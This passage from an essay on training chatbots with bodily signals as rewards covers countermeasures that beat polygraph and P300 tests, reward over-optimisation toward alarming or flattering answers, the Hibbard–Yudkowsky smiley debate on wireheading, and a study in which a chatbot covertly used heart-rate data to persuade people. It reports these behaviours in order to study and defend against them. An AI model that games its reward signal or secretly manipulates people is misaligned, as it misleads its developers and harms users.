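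Of the 96 innocent participants, 44 had also tried to make themselves look more truthful. Their average score was −3.9, on the deceptive side, while the other innocent participants averaged +4.6. The researchers conclude that the attempts backfired. But participants chose whether to try, and those who felt their hearts pounding at the accusation may have been the most likely to do so. The pounding would then explain both the attempt and the low score.

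### Brain waves are no exception

David Lykken, who invented the concealed information test, wrote in 1998 that countermeasures were unlikely to work against brain-wave tests. The waves appear within a few hundred milliseconds of an item, and nobody had shown that people could alter them at will. Some researchers recommend training robots on error-related potentials for a similar reason, describing these signals as automatic and involuntary.

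An automatic reaction depends on what an item means to a person, and the person can change that meaning in advance. In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (2004), Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues taught some participants to give the irrelevant items a private meaning. Those items then produced P300s too, and the probe no longer stood out.

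The first experiment tested three groups of 11 students on six details of a staged theft. The test detected nine of the 11 guilty students who used no countermeasures, but only two of the 11 who used them. It also wrongly flagged one of the 11 innocent students. The groups were small, so the true rates could be quite different, but such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results make a pass almost worthless as evidence of innocence. Nine of the 11 countermeasure users passed, and so did ten of the 11 innocent students. At those rates, if half the people tested are guilty and all the guilty use countermeasures, a pass lowers the chance that someone is guilty only from 50% to 47% (9/19).

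Mertens (2006), in *The Role of Psychophysiology in Forensic Assessments*, describes a more realistic trial with 79 students in five groups. The guilty ones broke into a computer and stole items from a virtual apartment, and could earn $100 if they succeeded. Even without countermeasures, the P300 revealed only 47% of the guilty participants. Mertens and Allen (2008), in the published version, report that countermeasures lowered the detection rate further, while innocent people remained protected. Brain fingerprinting, the commercial method, was as vulnerable as the others. They conclude that a guilty verdict from such a test is probably right but that an innocent verdict is uninformative.

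### A protocol built to resist

Rosenfeld's laboratory designed the Complex Trial Protocol, which separates recognising a word from deciding about it, partly to withstand countermeasures. In the laboratory's own studies, it has usually caught 90% to 100% of the people who used them. In *The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection*, Labkovsky and Rosenfeld (2011) had participants use countermeasures against between one and all five of the dates shown on the screen. The protocol caught at least 11 of the 12 people in every group and wrongly flagged one of 13 innocent students.

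Part of the test's resistance to countermeasures seems to come from a side effect of using them. In *Countermeasure Mechanisms in a P300-Based Concealed Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2010), one group made a special response to every irrelevant item but not to the probe. The probe's P300 grew, apparently because the probe now stood out as the only item that required no special response.

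Distraction has not defeated the protocol either. In an experiment with 45 students, the protocol detected 14 of the 15 who kept their minds busy with another task throughout the test. The distracted students also made more mistakes than the others, another sign that something was wrong.

Lukács, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol*, confirmed some of this resistance to countermeasures but also found one that substantially weakened the test. They tested people on their surnames and compared the probe with the irrelevant names in two ways. Against all the irrelevant names together, the area under the curve was 0.98 without countermeasures and 0.93 or 0.94 with them. Against only the irrelevant name with the largest P300, a stricter test meant to protect innocent people, the area fell from 0.98 to 0.78 with the more effective of two countermeasures.

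Suppose the probe produces a P300 of 10 microvolts and each of six irrelevant names produces one of 5. If a person raises two of the six to 10, the average for the irrelevant names rises only to 6.7, and the probe still exceeds it by 3.3. But the largest irrelevant P300 now equals the probe's, so the stricter test, which compares those two, shows no difference. An examiner who chooses the stricter test to avoid accusing innocent people therefore makes the test easier to beat.

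The results also cast doubt on using the test to search for facts that investigators do not know. An irrelevant name produced a larger response than the person's own name in 13 of the 31 people who used countermeasures, but in only one of the 15 guilty people who used none. If the names had been possible hiding places, investigators would have searched the wrong place in those cases.

The table below shows how many guilty people each brain-wave test detected when a resampling result of 90% or more counted as recognition.

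| Test | Without countermeasures | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stimulus protocol, details of a staged theft | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Three-stimulus protocol, birth dates | 12 of 13 | 6 of 12 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, birth dates, authors' own study | 13 of 13 | 57 of 60 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, surnames, independent study, all irrelevant names | 14 of 15 | 26 of 31 |
| Complex Trial Protocol, surnames, independent study, largest irrelevant response | 10 of 15 | 10 of 31 |

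The independent study caught 84% of countermeasure users with its best comparison, against 95% in the original study. Both studies used personal details, so neither tested how well the protocol detects someone who only glimpsed a detail of a crime, such as a scarf in the dark.

### Signs that someone is trying

A test that people can beat would still be useful if examiners could tell who was trying to beat it, and polygraph examiners commonly say they can. Honts and colleagues asked three instructors from the US government's polygraph school to judge from the recordings whether each participant had used countermeasures. The instructors' ratings were unrelated to what the participants had done (r = −0.01). Of their 44 judgments that someone had used countermeasures, 21 were about innocent people. Yet a police examiner had told an Ohio court that people use countermeasures for only one reason,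 "to cover deception".

Reaction time seemed a more promising way to detect countermeasures in brain-wave tests, because deciding what to do about an item takes a moment. When Rosenfeld and colleagues tested students on their birth dates, every student responded more slowly to the irrelevant dates while using countermeasures than any student had the week before. But in the experiment with the staged theft, the two groups' reaction times overlapped, and at least five students beat the test without being noticeably slow. In a follow-up, students were also able to disguise the delay.

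Later results were mixed. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld identified 41 of 60 countermeasure users by their reaction times, while Mertens and Allen found reaction times unsuitable for classifying people. Lukács and colleagues found no overall difference in how quickly the groups responded to the names.

A developer could not easily use this method with chatbot raters. In these tests, people press a button about half a second after a word appears, so a small delay is noticeable. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer for a minute before rating it may take several seconds longer because of a difficult sentence or a noise in the corridor. Countermeasures are also likely to be rare among raters, so most alarms would be false.

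### Who would do this to a measure of approval

If a bodily measure of approval compares the reaction to an answer with the reaction to another answer or with a resting baseline, people can try to manipulate it as they can a lie test. A rater who wants answer A to win can try to look pleased by A or displeased by B. The rater knows when to do this because the answer is on the screen, just as a thief taking a lie test recognizes the stolen item.

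Most paid raters have little reason to alter their signals. They face no punishment for an honest reaction, and the countermeasures that worked in experiments took instruction and some practice. But some raters may have a motive. If the employer also uses the headset to check that people are paying attention, a bored rater will want to appear attentive. Someone with strong political views, or a stake in a competing company, may want to push the model in a particular direction. And a rater who praises answers out of politeness may want their recorded reaction to match the praise.

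People with nothing to hide also try to influence their signals. Nearly half of the innocent participants tried to make their polygraph tests show that they were innocent, though they had only a dollar to gain. An honest rater might likewise dwell on how good an answer is so that the headset will register it. The recording would then show the effort as well as the approval, and a decoder trained on people who made no such effort might misread it.

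Raters might also learn to change their signals by accident. The National Research Council names biofeedback, in which people watch their own signals and learn to change them, as a plausible source of countermeasures. A developer who shows raters a live approval score, or pays a bonus for high attention, gives them that kind of practice for hours every week. A rater who never sees the score has to guess what the decoder responds to, which is easy for sweat or heart rate but harder for a pattern across dozens of electrodes.

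Pooling many raters limits what one manipulator can do, though less than with votes. A click counts once however strongly the rater feels, while a raw signal can be as large as the rater can make it. Take 100 raters, of whom 95 are honest. Their reactions favour A by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so about 55 of them prefer A and 40 prefer B. The other five want B to win and produce readings of −5. In a vote, A wins by 55 to 45. The average reading, however, is

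$$\frac{95 \times 0.2 + 5 \times (-5)}{100} = -0.06$$

and B wins. The developer can prevent this by capping every reading at 1 in either direction. The honest readings then add up to about 13 in favour of A, and the five manipulators can subtract only 5. Capping discards some information about strong feelings, which is one of the things a bodily measure was supposed to add.

### Changes that nobody intends

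Signals drift even when raters aren't trying to influence them, because people react less to things they have met many times (habituation). As a control, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested ten volunteers on their birth dates in three successive weeks without teaching them countermeasures. The response to the birth date shrank slightly by the third week, though the test still caught nine of the ten. A birth date keeps its meaning, but a rater may react much less to the thousandth slightly wrong answer than to the first.

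In the third week, the researchers told the students who had learned countermeasures to stop using them. Their reaction times returned to normal, which suggests that they did stop, but the test caught only seven of the 12, compared with six while they were using countermeasures. Nobody knows why, and the sample is small, but a rater who once experimented with changing their headset signals might keep producing altered signals for some time afterwards without meaning to.

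Fatigue, coffee and medicines can change signals too. Coffee may raise a rater's blood pressure, and beta-blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart conditions, slow the heart. Polygraph research offers little guidance on how much this matters, partly because experiments often exclude people who take such medicines. Honts and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone who took prescription medicine for high blood pressure, a heart condition or a psychological disorder. A company that recruits raters from the general public would hire many of these people.

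The effect on training depends on what kind of change it is. Write a reading as

$$x = o + g\,a$$

where a is the reaction that accompanies approval, o is an offset and g is a gain, meaning how strongly the reaction shows in the signal. If coffee only raises the offset, subtracting a baseline recorded just before each answer removes the problem. A change in gain survives the subtraction. Suppose that a fresh rater's readings rise by 10 for a good answer, but only by 7 for an equally good one late in the afternoon. A developer who tests the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon will conclude that the new one is 30% worse.

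Mixing the two models' answers in random order solves this, because tiredness then affects both equally. If a beta-blocker lowers a rater's gain all day, the developer can rescale the readings to that person's usual range. Rescaling also magnifies the noise, so that rater's readings remain less reliable. Occasionally asking for an ordinary rating would show whether the decoder still fits the person.

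None of this stops deliberate manipulation. Randomising the order does not stop a rater who can see the answer from adjusting their reaction to it. Hiding the model's name prevents raters from favouring a company, but they can still favour a political opinion. Accidental drift is probably more common than deliberate manipulation, and much easier to correct.

### Compared with a false rating

A recording can be useful even if people can sometimes fake it, because the alternative is a clicked rating, which anyone can falsify every time without training. In the 1994 experiment, only about half the guilty participants beat the polygraph even with training, and untrained attempts gave guilty people no measurable advantage. If approval measures are similar, a rater who wants to mislead the developer will find it much easier to click a false rating than to fake a brain recording.

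A measure that is hard to fake can still be wrong more often than one that is easy to fake. Suppose sincere clicks are always right, insincere clicks are always wrong, and a decoder is right 80% of the time. If insincere raters cannot influence the decoder, it is more accurate than the clicks only when more than 20% of ratings are insincere. If half of these raters learn to reverse its readings, the insincere share has to exceed about 29%. Insincerity is unlikely to be that common across a whole training set, where most answers are about recipes, homework and broken code.

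For some answers, recordings can be a better guide to what most people prefer than ratings are, even if they are right about fewer individuals, because insincere ratings tend to err in the same direction. Suppose 100 employees compare two answers, one of which praises their employer. Only 45 prefer the flattering answer, but 15 of the other 55 choose it to be safe, so it wins by 60 to 40. A decoder that is wrong about a random 20 of the 100 would show about 47 preferences for the flattering answer and 53 for the other. The decoder makes more errors than there are insincere ratings, but it still identifies the majority preference. The employer could try collecting the ratings anonymously before buying headsets.

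## When the AI learns to produce the signal

An AI system that earns reward for a bodily signal will learn to write whatever raises it. Raters need practice and good timing to fake a reaction, but training can change the same signal with no effort from them. They may be honest and attentive and still never notice. Lie detection has no precedent for this. Suspects sometimes try to beat the test, but the items on the examiner's list, such as a scarf, are the same for everyone and don't change after each session to provoke a stronger reaction.

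### How selection favours arousal

Suppose a decoder's output S is the sum of two things:

$$S = a + u$$

Here a is how much the reader approves of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, and u is how much the answer stirs the reader up for any other reason. A chatbot writes three kinds of answer. The sensational kind is alarming, mostly wrong, and very rare.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Approval | Arousal | Signal |
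|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sensational | 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 12 |

A developer who tested this signal on random pairs of answers would be very pleased with the result. When readers approve of one answer more than the other, the signal is higher for that answer about 99% of the time.

If the chatbot writes n answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest signal, it will keep a sensational answer whenever at least one of the n is sensational. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

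| Answers to choose from | Sensational answers among those kept | Average signal | Average arousal | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.6 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.2 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

At first the selection works as the developer intended, and approval rises with the signal. Then approval collapses while the signal keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the signal sees steady progress. Averaging the signal across readers does not remove this error, because the readers share it.

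Unlike selection, reinforcement learning changes the chatbot, so the sensational answers don't stay rare. If each round of training doubled their odds, they would go from one answer in a thousand to about half of all answers in ten rounds.

The collapse is not inevitable. If approval and arousal are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_u, then the expected gain in approval from a gain in the signal is

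$$\Delta a = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_u^2}\,\Delta S$$

When approval and arousal have equal spreads, half of every gain in the signal comes from approval, however hard the developer selects. The answers keep getting better, though much of the effort is wasted. In the table they get worse because the most extreme signals come only from arousal. Real answers may well resemble the table, since a clear and correct answer about tax forms can't get much better, while there is nearly always something more alarming to say. Nobody has measured this for chatbots. The simulated robot arm did worse once the brain signal's weight became too large, which shows at least that giving a helpful signal more weight can do harm.

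### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on rewarding smiles

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this problem long before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) suggested that developers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

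Hibbard's proposal was less naive than its critics sometimes suggest. Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that could reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. A later version, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, added a simulator to predict people's future happiness, so that the machine could weigh immediate gratification against long-term happiness.

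In 2003 Yudkowsky objected that a drug could produce happy faces and voices, and so could vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to supply either. Hibbard (2003) answered in an email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he enjoys hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but that this has never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

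The best-known version of the objection comes from a 2006 draft book chapter, in which Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario's assumptions contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising an outdated design. In 2004 Hibbard had replaced the permanent recogniser with one that would keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement or disagreement.

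Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem affects learning from labelled examples in general. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody can label them "not a smile". Once it can make them, people's frowns come too late to correct it. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell molecular smileys from human smiles, but said the question was which of them it would count as happiness. Hibbard (2006) responded that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley face is not a human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do.

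Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Magical Categories* with two objections. The first is that examples never fully determine a category. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly mythical story about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. It sorted the test photographs perfectly, but only because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The second objection is that a powerful machine could earn its reward by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles, even if its concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision would not help, because the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled people expressing agreement.

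### What the system knows and what it is rewarded for

Much of the quarrel comes from confusing whether a system can recognise happiness with what it earns reward for. Hibbard was right that a very capable machine wouldn't mistake a smiley for a happy person, but knowing the difference gives it no reason to prefer the happy person if both earn the same reward. A commenter on *Magical Categories*, whom another commenter identifies as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, made the point that a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but wouldn't do so by accident.

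The same distinction applies to chatbots. A good chatbot may be able to predict that the woman whose business plan counts the same income twice will wince at the truth, then check her figures and be grateful the next day. If its reward is a decoder's reading of her reaction in the first minute, training will still favour flattery. A better understanding of people doesn't correct this, and may help the chatbot find the flattery that works best on her.

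A decoder that correctly detected disapproval of sensational answers would remove the collapse in the table, but the chatbot could still increase its reward by changing how the reader reacts. For example, if the signal is strongest when an answer is better than expected, a few poor answers early in a conversation would lower the reader's expectations and make later answers look good.

Hibbard eventually reached a similar conclusion. *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) acknowledges that his machine would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He regarded this as the true error in the proposal and considered the smiley-face argument moot. He had by then moved on to the design in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), in which a machine's values depend on its model of the world instead of an incoming reward, to prevent it from deceiving itself with false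 observations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concedes that errors in the model would cause errors in the values. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which values of a closely related kind don't guarantee protection against wireheading (getting reward by tampering with its source), though Hibbard considered his own design different in spirit.

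A developer who wants to reward what readers really think can compute a reward only from something recorded, whether a brain wave or a click.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what a chatbot can do to people when it receives their bodily signals. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors. Each person held four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that argued against an opinion the person had chosen.

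In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with resting averages for both. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation, when each person had completed one conversation with sensing and one without.

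While the sensing was hidden, it raised the chatbot's average persuasiveness rating from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale, a gain of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole study, including conversations after the disclosure, people also moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts leave out three conversations in which the person started out neutral.

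After the disclosure, the gain in persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The disclosure always came halfway through, so its effect is hard to separate from the order of the conversations, and the drop may not mean that telling people protects them. There was also no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the effect on opinions. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it.

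The most important limit is that the researchers introduced the heart-rate data together with instructions to work out the person's state and adapt the chatbot's tone. Those instructions alone may change how the chatbot argues, even if the heart-rate figures are meaningless. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92% without, and this more assertive style may have been persuasive by itself.

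A pilot study tested the signals and the instructions separately, but it measured only whether adaptation was visible. Four judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of their judgements when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, in 15.1% with instructions alone, and in 2.8% with signals alone. The signals evidently affected what the chatbot wrote. Researchers could test whether the signals also made the chatbot more persuasive by keeping the instructions but supplying another person's heart rate and pupil size, much as the National Research Council suggested swapping polygraph recordings.

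The sample was also small and recruited through one university's channels, and participants discussed different topics in each condition. Nobody trained the chatbot on these signals. The experiment is evidence that a chatbot can influence people using signals they don't know they are sending. Training that rewarded the chatbot for its effect on the signals might produce stronger methods of influence, but the study provides no direct evidence of that.

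### Rewards without a person present

When a person wearing a headset has to read every answer, their reading speed limits how hard a developer can optimise. At a minute per answer, a thousand answers take about 17 hours. A program that predicts the person's brain response removes this limit, because it can score a million answers without anyone reading them. Donoso's proposal already allows for such predictions, and researchers have begun to train on them.

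Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded EEG from people in a driving simulator and analysed data from 20 of them. When the car in front braked suddenly, the drivers produced a P300-type wave. The researchers trained a small network to predict from images of the road whether this wave would be strong, and it was right 82% of the time. They then trained a self-driving program in simulation, without needing a driver present, and penalised it whenever the network predicted a strong response.

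The resulting programs scored 79 out of 100 on average in an emergency-braking test, compared with 16 for programs that had learned without any human signal. Programs trained on explicit feedback, from three people who compared 2,000 pairs of video clips, scored 66. The last comparison is much weaker than it looks. The scores varied by ±31 and ±39, and the researchers trained only five programs with each method. If these spreads are standard deviations, the standard error of the 13-point difference is

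$$\sqrt{\frac{31^2 + 39^2}{5}} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

The brain-based reward was clearly useful in this test, but these results don't show that it was better than ratings. The second test, a left turn through traffic, gave the same order with smaller differences.

The driving study has two advantages that a chatbot developer would lack. Strong responses to a braking car usually mean danger, so a program that avoids them is probably driving well, whereas a chatbot that avoided surprising its readers would become dull. The researchers could also measure success without brain data, because the simulator recorded how far each car got and whether it crashed. The reward subtracted 100 for every collision, and at most 1 per step for the predicted brain response.

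*Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Communications*) presents a more general predictor that anyone can now use in a web browser. The researchers trained a model on EEG from 88 people who had looked at 360 photographs. A user enters a picture or a sentence, and the model generates the average brain response each of the 88 people might produce. The researchers built it to help plan experiments, not to train AI systems, and they advise extra caution with text because the model learned only from pictures.

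Using the predicted brain wave as a reward for approval would reproduce the problem in the worked example. Between 400 and 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, the predicted wave is larger for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. It therefore tracks arousal, but only loosely, since its size correlated at 0.23 with people's arousal ratings for 1,078 pictures outside the training data. When the researchers entered statements about climate change, the model predicted stronger responses to frightening consequences than to ways of reducing the damage. A chatbot rewarded for a larger wave would learn to write about frightening consequences.

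Such models also predict responses to individual pictures much less well than their headline accuracy suggests. *SENSA* (2026) tested Concept2Brain on another EEG dataset and found a correlation of 0.62 between predicted and recorded responses. Most of this came from the general shape of the response, which is similar for almost any picture. When this shared part was removed, the correlation fell to 0.06. The lower figure is the relevant one for a reward, which has to distinguish one output from another. When a developer optimises against such a weak signal, most of the apparent gains are likely to be errors of the predictor.

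Better predictors will probably come, and the method for exploiting them already exists. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes how neuroscientists use models of this kind to generate images that maximise the predicted activity of a chosen brain region, in order to find out what the region responds to. A developer could use the same search as a test, generating answers that maximise the decoder's output and asking people what they think of them. If the answers are mostly alarming nonsense, the developer will know before training begins.

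### Ratings can go wrong in the same way

Comparing an over-optimised bodily signal with ratings that nobody has optimised against would be unfair. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated over-optimisation in ordinary reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against an imitation, the large model's score for those answers typically rose and then fell, as approval does in the worked example.

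Flattery is the clearest case outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to praise and agree with users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

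*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the experiments rated the flattering answers as better.

A developer who avoids bodily signals still faces over-optimisation, but the system learns to exploit different things. Training on ratings tends to reward agreement and a confident tone, while training on bodily signals would probably reward arousal and perhaps pleasant surprises. Sincere ratings have the advantage that a reader who feels alarmed by an answer can still give it two out of ten. No published experiment has optimised a chatbot equally hard against both and compared the results, so we don't know which would fail sooner.

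### Defences

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate the decoder frequently. The developer collects new recordings and new considered ratings, then adjusts the decoder to fit them. Hibbard's 2004 design, which kept relearning happiness from people's agreement, was an early version of this.

The new data have to come from the chatbot as it is now. In the worked example, a random sample of 50 answers from the original chatbot has only a 5% chance of containing a sensational one. If each of the 50 were instead selected from a thousand answers, about 32 would be sensational, and readers' low ratings would expose the mistake at once. If training doubles the odds of sensational answers in every round, a developer who recalibrates after five rounds will find them in about 3% of answers, compared with half after ten rounds.

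Yudkowsky's objection about timing is much weaker for a chatbot in a developer's test environment than for a machine that controls a galaxy, because people can still reject the chatbot's answers and retrain it. But recalibration corrects only the errors that the new ratings reveal, and a chatbot that can no longer gain by alarming people may start doing something else that the decoder overrates.

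Combining several signals helps if they fail in different ways. EEG, heart rate and skin conductance may all rise with arousal, so a chatbot could raise all of them with the same trick. Adding an explicit rating to the bodily signal works better. In the worked example, the excellent answer then gets 10 + 9 = 19 and the sensational one gets 12 + 2 = 14. But if training then led to an answer with an arousal of 20, its total would be 22 + 2 = 24 and it would win. Using the lower of the two numbers instead of their sum prevents this, because the new answer would get 2 and the excellent one 9. The drawback is that a good answer can't win if either measure misses its quality.

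A developer can also limit the optimisation. The usual way is to penalise drift from the original chatbot, as in Donoso's formula, where β is the strength of the penalty. If training maximises the signal minus this penalty, the best it can do is to make each kind of answer's new share proportional to

$$\text{original share} \times e^{S/\beta}$$

For the three kinds of answer in the worked example, this gives:

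| Strength of the penalty, β | Sensational answers | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6.7 |
| 1 | 6% | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 2.2 |

A strong penalty prevents much of the possible improvement, and a weak one lets the sensational answers dominate. The developer can't tell from the signal where to stop, because it increases with each row of the table.

To find that point, the developer needs explicit judgements that are kept out of training. People periodically rate a sample of the chatbot's current answers after checking them carefully. If the signal keeps rising while these ratings level off or fall, the developer should stop or recalibrate. This need not be expensive, since about 50 ratings at each stage would easily reveal the drop in approval from 8.3 to 4.6 in the selection example. Detecting rare, serious faults would require many more.

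Held-out ratings lose their value if the developer uses them too often. A developer who tries a hundred training settings and keeps the one with the best held-out ratings has begun to optimise for those ratings, including the raters' weakness for flattery. Ratings from regular users also can't reveal the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012, since people whose standards the chatbot has lowered will sincerely approve of worse answers. At least some of the raters should therefore be people who haven't been using the chatbot.

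## What being measured does to people and institutions

Wearing a headset can change a rater's answers even if nobody looks at the recording. People tend to answer differently when they believe a machine can check what they say, whether or not the machine works. Psychologists have used this effect since 1971 to get more candid answers, and it is part of the reason the polygraph appeals to security agencies.

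### A fake machine that changes answers

Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the method in *The Bogus Pipeline* (1971). The name refers to a fake direct line to a person's real attitudes. The experimenter attaches electrodes to a participant and says a machine can detect how much the participant agrees with a statement. To convince the participant, the experimenter asks a few questions whose answers the researchers secretly obtained earlier, and makes the dial show those answers. The participant then has to predict what the machine will show on the topic the researchers are studying. The machine measures nothing, but a participant who believes in it will expect it to reveal a flattering lie. Polygraph examiners use the card demonstration in much the same way.

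In the same year, Sigall and Richard Page used the method in *Current Stereotypes* to test whether white students' prejudice had declined as much as surveys suggested. Students who believed the machine worked described Black Americans less favourably than students who filled in an ordinary questionnaire.

Neal Roese and David Jamieson combined 31 studies in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* (1993). On average, the fake machine made answers less flattering by about 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person on the machine gave a less flattering answer than about two-thirds of the people not on it. If ratings of a chatbot had a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale, the same shift would be about 0.8 points.

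Less flattering answers aren't necessarily more truthful. A student who is unsure how prejudiced he is may report more prejudice than he feels, because he fears the machine will show it. Thomas Ostrom raised similar doubts in 1973, and most of the studies have no independent record of attitudes to check the answers against.

For *Truth and Consequences* (2003), Michele Alexander and Terri Fisher asked students how many sexual partners they had had. Women reported an average of 2.6 when they thought somebody might see their answers, 3.4 when they answered anonymously, and 4.4 when they believed they were on a lie detector. Men's averages hardly changed (3.7, 4.2 and 4.0). These answers can be partly checked, because in a closed group with as many men as women, both must have the same average number of partners of the other sex. The answers therefore became more plausible as the women's average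 approached the men's. The check is loose because students also have partners outside the group. Anonymity alone produced nearly half of the increase in the women's average.

The effect on chatbot raters is likely to be smaller than on students asked about prejudice or sex, because few people feel a need to lie about a recipe. The illusion also depends on a convincing demonstration, and raters can look up how accurate EEG headsets are. The effect could still matter for polite raters who praise boring answers because their employer seems to expect it.

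### Usefulness without accuracy

Some supporters of the polygraph say it works partly by intimidation. McCuin (2017), who favoured using it to find leakers in the White House, quoted a friend who said the machine is "often little more than a prop" and that the mere threat of it produces admissions. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports a similar view that people who believe in the test may admit misconduct out of fear.

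In 2003, the National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening could deter violations, bring out more admissions, discourage unsuitable applicants and increase public confidence, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. All of these effects depend on what people believe about the test, so a machine that records nothing could produce them too.

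An agency could measure how much of the benefit comes from the recordings by randomly dividing people into three groups. Suppose 5 in 100 admit a violation in an ordinary interview, 15 in 100 when the examiner uses a convincing dummy, and 18 in 100 when the polygraph is real. Belief in the machine then accounts for 10 extra admissions and the recordings for 3. An agency that compared only the real polygraph with the ordinary interview would credit the recordings with all 13.

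Benefits that depend on belief in the test also shrink when people learn how often it is wrong. A professional spy is more likely to have learned this than a clerk with a minor lapse to confess.

The same experiment would work for raters. One group wears no headset, another wears a headset that is switched off, and a third wears a working one. The developer compares only the clicked ratings. If the first two groups differ, wearing the headset has changed the ratings. With about 95 raters in each group, a statistical test would detect an effect as large as the bogus pipeline's average about four times out of five.

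A developer might welcome the change if it makes polite raters more candid, but the decoder's output would have played no part in improving the ratings. The change could also confuse later comparisons. If a developer trains one chatbot on ratings from people with headsets and another on ratings from people without them, both the signals and the ratings will differ, and the developer cannot tell which caused any difference between the chatbots.

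### The Department of Energy cuts back

The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in March 1999 after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. It started with about 800 employees in high-risk programmes. Congress soon ordered it to cover 13,000, and expanded the screening again the next year even though the energy secretary had said that 800 would be enough.

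Some of the scientists who would have to take the test objected. A document list from the Federation of American Scientists includes an October 1999 study by senior staff at Sandia National Laboratories, who expected polygraph testing to weaken national security. The list also includes a paper in the journal *Polygraph* by Vance MacLaren, who says screening makes a valuable contribution to security.

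The National Research Council's 2003 report for the Department of Energy objected to vague screening questions as well as false alarms. An employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know whether a careless remark at a conference counts. The examiner may not know either, so even a perfect lie detector would give an unclear result.

The department took more than three years to change its policy. An October 2006 rule ended polygraph screening without a specific cause and barred the department from deciding who could access secrets based on a polygraph result alone. The number of people covered fell from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service.

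The rule listed five causes for a test. Some were specific, such as evidence of unreported foreign contacts or the investigation of a particular incident, but another was random selection for a counterintelligence evaluation. Spies are as rare among randomly selected employees as among employees in general, so a failed test in this group is no stronger a sign of spying than it was before. The department had taken the research evidence into account, but it kept some of the practice that the evidence counted against.

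### The Pentagon's search for leakers

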